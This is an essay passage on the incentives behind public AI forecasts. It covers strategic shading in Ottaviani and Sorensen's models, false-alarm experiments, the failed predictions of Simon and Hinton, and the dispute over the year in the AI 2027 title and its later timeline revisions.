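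Stories about their profits are selective as well. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. Someone with no skill betting at fair odds would have at most about a one in 55,000 chance of doing that. Luck would be a reasonable explanation if a million people had tried, but not if only a hundred had. Preseen's tournament results have been mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten, its AI finished third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was 40th partway through the summer one.

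## What forecasters gain and lose by being wrong

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they want a good score. Most people who make public predictions about AI never receive a score. Instead, they gain or lose readers, jobs, invitations and the respect of colleagues, and few of the people who decide these things score the predictions.

Even an audience that checks predictions carefully can encourage dishonest ones. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse two kinds of reward. Forecasters stay too close to the common view when an audience judges their talent by their forecasts and assumes those forecasts are honest, but move too far from it when only the most accurate forecaster wins anything.

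### Staying close to the common view

In both models, everyone knows the common view of some quantity. Each forecaster also has private evidence about the quantity, which is right on average but contains random errors. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is more reliable. Suppose people generally expect the best AI score on a benchmark to reach 40% by the end of the year, and one forecaster's own research points to 60%. If the common view and the research are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 50%.

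In the talent model, the audience sees the result and then judges how good the forecaster's private evidence was. A talented forecaster's evidence tends to be closer to the truth, but at the start neither the audience nor the forecaster knows how talented the forecaster is. The audience can't see the evidence, but if it assumes the forecast is honest, it can infer the evidence from it. An honest forecast of 50% means the research pointed to 60%.

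The forecaster wants the audience to think that the research pointed to the actual result. The research pointed to 60%, but the forecaster's best guess of the result is 50%. The forecaster therefore benefits from publishing 45%, which is what an honest person would have published if their research had pointed to 50%. In general, if an honest forecast gives the private evidence a weight of w, the shaded forecast gives it a weight of w², so here the weight falls from a half to a quarter.

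An audience that knows forecasters shade their predictions will allow for it, but this gives forecasters a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium exists in which forecasts reveal everything the forecaster knows. In one equilibrium, forecasters say only whether their evidence points above or below the common view. These forecasts aren't biased, but they leave out much of what the forecaster knows. A researcher who says only that AI will progress "faster than most people expect" gives about this much information.

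The model assumes that forecasters know their own ability no better than the audience does. Forecasters who do know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because reliable evidence justifies moving further from the consensus, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study in which older forecasters strayed further from the consensus, as this reasoning would predict, although age could matter for other reasons.

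If the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors, forecasters no longer have an incentive to shade their forecasts. A scoring rule is such a commitment. The problem in the talent model arises because the audience tries to infer more about forecasters than their errors reveal.

### Exaggerating to win a contest

In the contest model, a very large number of people forecast at the same time, and the one closest to the result wins. Most forecasts cluster around the common view of 40%, because every forecaster gives it some weight. A forecaster who expects 50% can say 51% instead and be almost as likely to be right. Fewer rivals will have chosen 51%, so if it is right, fewer people will share the prize.

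In equilibrium, everyone gives their private evidence too much weight. When it is exactly as reliable as the common view, the formula in the model gives it a weight of 62% instead of 50%. The same forecaster would then publish different numbers for different audiences:

| How the audience rewards forecasters | Published forecast |
|---|---|
| Judges their talent and assumes they are honest | 45% |
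| Judges only the size of the error | 50% |
| Rewards only the winner | 52.4% |

The distortion can be much larger on a yes/no question. Suppose ten people all believe that an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a deadline. The best Brier score wins a prize, and people who tie for first place share it. Nine of them report 60%. The tenth can expect:

| Tenth person's report | Share of prize if it happens | Share if it doesn't | Expected share | Expected Brier score |
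|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | **0.24** |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Reporting 100% makes the expected Brier score much worse but multiplies the expected prize by six. Against these nine rivals, reporting 61% would raise the expected prize just as much. But the rivals can reason the same way, and each has to report a more extreme probability than the others to win.

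In one equilibrium, six people report 100% and four report 0%. The six share the prize with probability 0.6 and the four share it with probability 0.4, so everyone again expects a tenth of the prize and nobody gains by switching. The average forecast is still 60%, but a reader would think the ten people disagreed completely. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a similar result for very large contests. When everyone has the same information, the spread of the forecasts matches the probabilities they all believe.

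Some real contests work like this. In its survey of economists, which Denrell and Fang studied, the Wall Street Journal typically rewards the most accurate forecaster with an article. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasts in which high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as the contest model predicts.

Someone who makes predictions about AI may face both kinds of reward. Universities judge talent when they hire, while journalists reward the winner who "called it." A young researcher may therefore have reason to sound more conventional than they are, and a commentator more extreme.

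### A laboratory test with coloured balls

These models are hard to test on real forecasters because nobody else knows what they privately believe. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the talent model with balls that had a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The core stood for the event to be forecast. In each round, one participant, the reporter, saw a ball's shell and announced a colour.

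The ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched, while in the other the shell gave no information about the core. A second participant, the evaluator, heard the report, saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, so reporters made money by seeming well informed.

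Blue cores were always more common, making up 60% of the balls in some rounds and 80% in others. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say "blue", but those who saw an orange shell could lie. Whether lying paid depended on what they should then expect the core to be:

| Blue cores | Chance of an orange core after an orange shell | Better report if the evaluator trusts it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | Orange |
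| 80% | 43% | Blue |

Once they had experience of the game, reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The direction of this difference fits the theory, in which honesty and lying are both possible equilibria when 60% of the cores are blue. The theory doesn't explain why 30% of the reporters were mostly truthful under both conditions, even when it cost them money. Meloso and colleagues suggest that these reporters disliked lying.

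Evaluators followed the theory less closely. When lying is common, a wrong report of "blue" reveals less about the reporter's evidence, because the reporter may have seen an orange shell that correctly matched the core and lied about it. Given how often reporters lied, evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn after a wrong "blue" at 40% in the first condition and 44% in the second. Their average estimates were 35% and 30%, so they judged errors more harshly in the second condition, where errors were less informative. This made lying less profitable, but with 80% blue cores lying was still profitable.

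In another version, computers that treated every report as truthful replaced the human evaluators. With 60% blue cores, the share of truthful choices rose by 17 percentage points, to about two-thirds. With 80% blue cores it hardly changed, as the theory predicts, because lying to a trusting evaluator benefits the reporter in that case. When the computers began with uncertain estimates of reporters' honesty and updated them from experience, people lied about as often as they did to human evaluators. Some of the lying therefore seems to have come from reporters' doubts that evaluators would believe them.

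Meloso and colleagues conclude that clients should trust experts more when the subject is uncertain, and less when nearly everyone already expects the same outcome. A researcher who saw early evidence of rapid AI progress while almost all colleagues expected slow progress was in much the same position as a reporter in the experiment who saw an orange shell when 80% of the cores were blue. The evidence was worth sharing, but keeping quiet was better for the researcher's reputation.

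### When a warning pays the person who gives it

Many public statements about AI are warnings rather than probabilities. A person who warns may raise a false alarm, and a person who stays silent may miss a real danger. Suppose that a false alarm costs the forecaster F, a miss costs M, and being right costs nothing. If the danger has probability p, warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. Warning is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

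> p > F / (F + M)

A city can use the same rule with the costs to its residents, but here F and M are the costs to the forecaster, which depend on the audience. With some invented costs:

| Audience | F | M | Warning pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who already worry about AI | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| People who punish both errors equally | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| People tired of exaggerated claims about AI | 4 | 1 | 80% |

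Two researchers who both see a 30% chance of a serious AI accident within five years may seem to the public to disagree, because their colleagues react differently to mistakes. Suppose one works among people who worry about AI and would forgive a false alarm but not a failure to speak up. That researcher warns of an accident. The other's colleagues would laugh at a false alarm but excuse a failure to foresee an accident, because they would have missed it too. That researcher says nothing or calls the fears overblown.

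For human extinction, M is zero because nobody would be left to criticise a miss. The threshold is then 100%, so people who do warn must have reasons other than their later reputation. (Companies and campaign groups have further incentives of their own.)

Both researchers could avoid the choice by publishing the 30% figure, but this helps only if their audiences treat it as a probability. If one audience reads it as a prediction of disaster and the other as reassurance, the forecaster still faces both losses.

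### Whether false alarms cost trust

Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn tested this with a game about icy roads. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the game in full.

Students managed a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of the company's imaginary money, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000. It therefore paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. (In the formula, F is $1,000 and M is $4,000, the extra cost of a freezing night without salt.) Most of the students also received advice from a computer, which told different groups to salt at different thresholds. After the removal of outliers, 354 students remained:

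| Computer advised salting at | Share of warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance compares how often students followed the computer's advice with how often students without advice made the same choices. A figure of 1 means the advice had no influence.

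Students trusted the computer less when it raised more false alarms, but only by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Compliance rose as false alarms fell, then dropped at the 40% threshold, where the computer missed most of the freezing nights. LeClerc suggests misses may have begun to do harm by then. A forecaster who warns only when almost certain may therefore keep people's trust but lose influence over what they do.

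Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to how well students heeded warnings when they received only advice. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could be due to chance.

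This experiment tested false alarm rates only from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what happens to someone whose warnings are nearly all false. The students also got quick feedback from an anonymous computer. People who warn about AI may make only a few major predictions in a career, and their audiences often already have strong opinions about them.

### Numbers and words after an unlikely event

Forecasters also risk their credibility when they say that something probably won't happen. In the first of three experiments in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. Some read that the lava was "unlikely" to extend 3.5 km, others read that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, and two more groups read both expressions, one with the word first and the other with the number first. Everyone then learned that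 the lava had flowed further than 3.5 km.

The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, though an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The loss was greatest when the forecast used only the word "unlikely" and smallest when it used only the number. Putting the number in brackets after "unlikely" led to a significantly greater loss than using the number alone. When asked how correct the forecast had been, people rated it higher if the number came before the word.

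In two further experiments, about floods and forest fires, ranges such as 10–30% protected credibility about as well as a single figure. Forecasters therefore don't need to sound more precise than they are. However, the wording had no effect on whether people would evacuate after the next forecast, and no consistent effect on how much they would pay for insurance. Lost credibility may affect what people do less than how they rate the forecaster, at least in imaginary disasters, where they lose nothing by being cautious.

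Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, explain the result by which outcome the wording draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so the forecast seems wrong if it does. They found that forecasters lost credibility when their wording emphasized the outcome that did not occur, even when they had thought that outcome less probable. Someone who says there is "a small chance" of an AI disaster by 2030 draws attention to the disaster, and may seem wrong if none occurs, despite having expected none.

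Giving a number doesn't always protect a forecaster's credibility. Jenkins and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the format of the forecast made no difference when a "likely" event failed to happen. If AGI doesn't arrive by a certain year, someone who gave it a 70% chance might therefore lose as much credibility as someone who called it "likely". A grader could still give the numerical forecast partial credit.

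### Herbert Simon and "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The prediction is usually dated to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, gives 1960, and The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) gives 1956. Even counting from 1965, the deadline was 1985, and no machine of that time came close to being able to do any human work.

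Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate how bold the prediction was. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and dealing with others face to face. His technical claim was still wrong, but the qualification makes his economic forecast more moderate, because people can keep jobs that machines can do if the machines are more useful elsewhere.

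In a 1957 talk, Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That had clearly failed by 1967, and a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon still won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. These prizes can't show that people forgave his other failed prediction, because both came before 1980, the earlier of its two plausible deadlines.

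Simon is still remembered for the twenty-year prediction. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online collection of failed AI predictions, describes his two prizes and explains why he was wrong. An annotated reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, is more favorable about the book, commenting that he was wrong about the long-term effects of computers, "but everyone was". Some computer scientists were less wrong, though. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than 50 years away.

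Early optimism may have harmed the field more than it harmed Simon. According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers had realised by the early to mid-1970s how hard the problem was, and few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In the 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against claiming too much. British and American funders cut their support for AI research around 1973. Broken promises may have contributed, but so did disappointing results, and no one can say how much any one prediction mattered.

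### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

When Hinton made his 2016 prediction about radiologists, he compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody there objected.

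The ten years have passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an economist's estimate that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in that time. The AI Forecast Ledger's higher figure covers different years. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

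In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* also reports that he thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim about image analysis is easier to defend, but it undermines his advice, because radiologists also confer with other doctors, and some perform procedures. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

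Hinton's failed prediction evidently didn't prevent him from winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, three years after his five-year deadline. Newspapers still call him the "Godfather of AI", often in the same headline that says he was wrong. But he has had to explain the prediction repeatedly, and people who doubt his later warnings about AI can bring it up.

Two such cases aren't enough to show that wrong predictions generally do forecasters little harm. Simon and Hinton won their prizes for research, and a person known only for forecasting would have no such achievements to protect their reputation. The two men are also a selected sample, since a junior researcher who made the same prediction and then failed to find a job would probably not appear in any archive. No one can know how much more influence Simon and Hinton would have had without these predictions. A fair test would start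 with many researchers of similar standing, record all their predictions, and compare the later careers of those who were right and those who were wrong.

Hinton's error may have hurt other people. A doctor writing in The New Republic, who was at university in 2016, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. So few people can't explain a national shortage, which also reflects an ageing population and growing demand for scans. But if a false alarm mostly hurts students, F is small for the person who raises it, and a famous scientist has little reason to be careful. A new doctor who ignored Hinton and started radiology training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 or 2022, just after his first deadline passed. By 2025 the average radiologist in the United States earned $571,000.

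## Whether to name a date: the arguments and the case of AI 2027

If Hinton had said only that software would one day read scans better than radiologists, nobody could have marked him wrong. Yudkowsky does roughly this with AI. He thinks it is very likely to kill everyone, but he has repeatedly refused to say in which year. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, put a year in the title of its best-known work, AI 2027.

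### Knowing what will happen but not when

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky set out his main argument for refusing to name a date. He thinks people can often tell that a technology is coming but almost never when. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men were doing the work themselves, so outsiders had even less chance of getting the date right.

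People say "fifty years", in Yudkowsky's view, when they can't see how to do the thing, and they may still be unable to see it two years beforehand. He thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. When the question asked about every task instead, the figure was 44 years. (A commenter suspected that the first group answered later because they had just dated a series of increasingly difficult jobs.)

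In 2021 Yudkowsky used the same argument against a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had used biological "anchors" such as the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

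Yudkowsky's reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, opens with an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that the computing power AGI needs depends on methods nobody has invented yet, so nobody can estimate it until they are close to building AGI. A defender of the report answered that it was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it.

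Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the dispute, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and with being right in most disagreements with her contemporaries, but judges that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Yudkowsky had also thought her dates too late. Cotra's forecast can be scored because she published probabilities, while Yudkowsky's essay can't be. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the 10% probability she gave for its arrival by 2031 will get a Brier score of 0.81.

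His historical examples don't show how often experts misjudge dates, because he picked Wright and Fermi for having been wrong. Asterisk checked AI scientists' predictions for 32 milestones over six years and found them about right overall. Even if timing is very hard to predict, that is only a reason to avoid narrow ranges. Cotra's range was wide, with 40% of the probability between 2031 and 2052 and more than 20% after 2100. Someone who knows only that AGI will probably arrive this century can still give a probability for each decade.

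### What a missed date discredits

In December 2025 Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asking readers to correct his view that Open Philanthropy had relied on bad timelines. In the discussion, he recalled shaking his head at the title *AI 2027*. He thought its authors were giving up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, "at the expense of more cooperative actors".

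The last part of the complaint is the most serious. If 2027 passes uneventfully, critics may dismiss everyone who warns about AI, including people who never mentioned that year. The authors would suffer only part of that loss of credibility, so they had less reason to be careful than the whole group that shares their concern.

One commenter thought the title would make little difference, because nobody will hold the year against the authors if AI has clearly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have been no better if it still looks normal. This argument leaves out the case in which AI has advanced a great deal but nothing like the scenario has happened. Two more years might have helped in that case.

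Refusing to give a date doesn't protect people from being accused of crying wolf. One writer asked Twitter users to name specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and no reply met the writer's standard. Yet commentators were already accusing AI safety advocates of crying wolf, often by treating a proposal for regulation as a prediction of disaster. Some had accused Hinton, whose 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years can't be proved wrong until 2043.

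Yudkowsky is often criticized too, partly because his warnings have no deadline. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and they complain that no single text sets out the argument they want to answer. They have a stake in the dispute, since they published the piece on the website of Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

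In the experiments, false alarms reduced trust somewhat, but nobody has tested a warning with a year in its title or measured how much one group's missed date harms another group.

### One year in the headline

A forecaster can publish a wide range of dates and still see a single year in the headlines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that academics may hope people will read a named year as the median, but that most people read it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

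This is a good reason not to give one year alone, but a weaker reason to give no figures, because other people will supply a year. Astral Codex Ten describes Yudkowsky as having given Caplan even odds on 2030 in their bet, "albeit not totally seriously". The terms don't imply even odds, because Caplan paid up front and Yudkowsky could earn interest on the money. If Yudkowsky had published a probability, nobody would have needed to infer one from the bet.

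### Whether the date affects what to do

The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US thinks people spend far too much time on timelines. A campaign to pause AI makes sense whether the danger is two years away or ten, so a new forecast rarely changes what campaigners should do. Some people have abandoned good projects that would have produced results in 2029 and spent months looking for faster, worse ones. Yudkowsky's essay borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if aliens were due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing now.

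That is a good argument for any measure that is worthwhile at every plausible date. It doesn't help someone choose between measures that take different amounts of time. Suppose one project would do 10 units of good but takes five years, and another would do 6 units within months. If the long project is worthless once transformative AI arrives, and p is the chance of its arriving within five years, the long project is better when

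> 10(1 − p) > 6, or p < 40%

A person should choose the long project if they put p at 20% and the short one if they put it at 60%. Ord faced a similar choice about whether to write a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving before then at 20%, so the book kept 80% of its expected value.

Timelines used to affect whether people thought safety research should start at all. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that people with "short" timelines once expected advanced AI in 10 or 20 years and argued for starting the research at once. Their opponents saw no sign that advanced AI would arrive within 30 years and thought preparing for it would waste time. The gap has since narrowed among people who follow AI closely. A commenter replied that it hasn't narrowed elsewhere, citing a room of computational physicists who had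 recently laughed when someone asked whether AI would soon replace them.

People may also keep a short timeline secret because they worry about how others will react to it. A contributor to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in and miss the point about risk. If this one person's memory of a confidential event is accurate, the secrecy may have avoided encouraging a race, but it also prevented outsiders from checking a belief that could affect where a large funder's money went.

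### What people gain from naming a date

One reply to Yudkowsky was that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, so that others can correct them if it doesn't arrive and so that the public treats the problem as urgent.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who worked on *AI 2027*, has publicly corrected a dated prediction. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060. By July 2022 AI had done much better on two benchmarks than he and most other forecasters had expected. He wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress and moved his median to about 2050. If he had said only that AGI would come eventually, he would have had no date to revise in public.

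Lifland learned from forecasts he could check within a year or so. If he had forecast only for 2060, he would have learned nothing from it by 2022. In the Redwood Research piece on Anthropic's forecast, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making predictions at all, but for this reason he wishes it had added intermediate ones that could be checked before powerful AI arrives.

The argument that naming a date conveys urgency is less simple. Some commenters thought *AI 2027* would have attracted less attention under another title, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview a month after publication. But the title names a year earlier than its authors' median forecasts, so it gets some of that attention by making the danger sound closer than they think it is.

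The third argument for naming a date is that people who refuse usually reveal a forecast anyway, in a form nobody can score. A critic made this case against Yudkowsky in the December discussion, citing:

- his 2030 bet with Caplan;
- a tweet suggesting that young children might not live to see kindergarten, which the critic took to imply about 2028;
- his repeated attacks on forecasts around 2050, when he had hardly ever objected to very early ones.

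The critic thought all this implied that Yudkowsky's median for AI able to destroy humanity was between 2028 and 2030. If such AI arrives after 2037, which the critic considered about as likely as not, that implied forecast would prove worse than Cotra's published one.

The bet is poor evidence, as Yudkowsky warned, and a tweet is hard to convert into a median. But he also wrote in his 2021 essay that, by his own model, Cotra's distributions are too long. Taken at face value, that commits him to a probability above 10% by 2031 and above 50% by 2052, but not to a date of 2028 or 2030. The critic is therefore right that Yudkowsky has made predictions about timing, but presents them as more precise than they were.

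### How *AI 2027* got its year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, but the draft was nearly finished and changing the year would have taken a lot of rewriting. When the scenario was published that April, Lifland's median was 2031. One co-author later explained that the scenario represented Kokotajlo's view and that the others found 2027 plausible enough to help.

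When Yudkowsky complained about the title, Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake. But the team's survey on the name suggests that a change would have been hard. Kokotajlo's first two choices were "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". His third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", left out the year, but its proposed web address included it. He now thinks only the third would have been an improvement.

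Another forum user asked why the authors hadn't picked 2029 or 2030, which fell between their medians. A co-author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the authors are open about it. The authors did disclose their forecasts, but not where most readers would look. The interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) says visitors to the website read a story first and have to click through to appendices for the numerical forecasts.

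The way people write scenarios also tends to make the dates too early. Writers ask what is most likely to happen next, write it down and repeat. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. The writer picks three months every time, so the story ends after 15 months. But the chance that all five steps are quick is only 0.6⁵, or 8%. The most likely outcome is two slow steps and three quick ones, which takes 33 months. A commenter raised this objection to the authors' claim that 2027 was close to their most likely year.

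### Later dates and the January headlines

The AI Futures Project has published the history of both forecasters' medians for AGI. The earliest figures are reconstructions from other forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
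| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The changes to Kokotajlo's forecast that made news were small compared with earlier ones. Between 2018 and 2021, he brought his median date about 40 years closer. In November 2025 he said his timeline was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus took this as an admission of defeat in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and a White House adviser also complained.

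Marcus wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. In fact, Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, so he thought the chance was close to even. Marcus also made a dated prediction, with no stated doubt, that AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. A few months later, Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance of transformative AI within that term.

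At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that superintelligence was now due in 2034, instead of late 2027 as in the scenario. The newspapers were comparing a mode (2027) with a result from median settings (2034). They also presented the new date as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings, which the website displayed by default. The Independent mentioned a delay of about three years, but a reader who compared the two dates would get seven.

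The story changed further as other outlets retold it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version of the Guardian's article, has a headline meaning that the end will come later and AI will no longer destroy the world soon. Its text kept the warning that 2027 had only been a "most likely" guess and that some team members expected later dates. *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), from the Hungarian site Qubit, left that warning out. Its headline means that AI isn't developing fast enough and the end of the world must wait. It also turned the model's central estimate into a lower limit by reporting that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s *at the earliest*.

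The group was ridiculed and spent time on a correction. It is hard to say whether it was harmed in other ways, because no one has measured whether officials or donors trusted it less. Readers may have been harmed more than the group, since someone who took 2034 as a new deadline would have thought AGI was eight years away, when Kokotajlo still saw about a one in four chance of it by the end of 2028.

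### Earlier dates in 2026

In its next revisions, the group instead moved its dates earlier, first in April 2026 and again, slightly, in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's model and evidence had improved and that the group felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would choose it with no human researchers over the best human team with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually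 all tasks before 2028.

The main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the 80% is a share of the doubling on a log scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4%. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events overall were still behind the scenario.

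They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
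| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on the same few months of information about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. At the low end, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

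Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important data. OpenAI soon released more detailed figures, which showed progress on a similar measure speeding up only slightly. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems can complete grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which have to be easy to mark.

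In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people want a fire alarm because it makes leaving socially safe, and predicted that no sign of approaching AGI would be clear enough to work as one. He described an experiment in which smoke filled a waiting room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who stayed calm. The evidence in November fit his prediction, because some well-informed people saw an emergency and others saw a small increase. Anyone who waits for agreement before naming a date may therefore wait until the date has passed.

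The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI that month, from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reports the change in *'I was seriously wrong'*, which takes its title from an expert's admission of error. No deadline had passed and nothing had yet proved 2031 wrong, but readers could see how far Sentinel's view had moved because it had given a year. Sentinel's change is only limited support for Lifland and colleagues if both groups were reacting to the same news.

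This time the criticism was that the forecasters had been slow. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks people should have made many of these changes months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

In January, the group complained that newspapers made it sound confident about 2027. Its November update risks giving the same impression, because the full title states that it looks like the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all" and leaves the probabilities to the text.

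### When frequent revision is a fault

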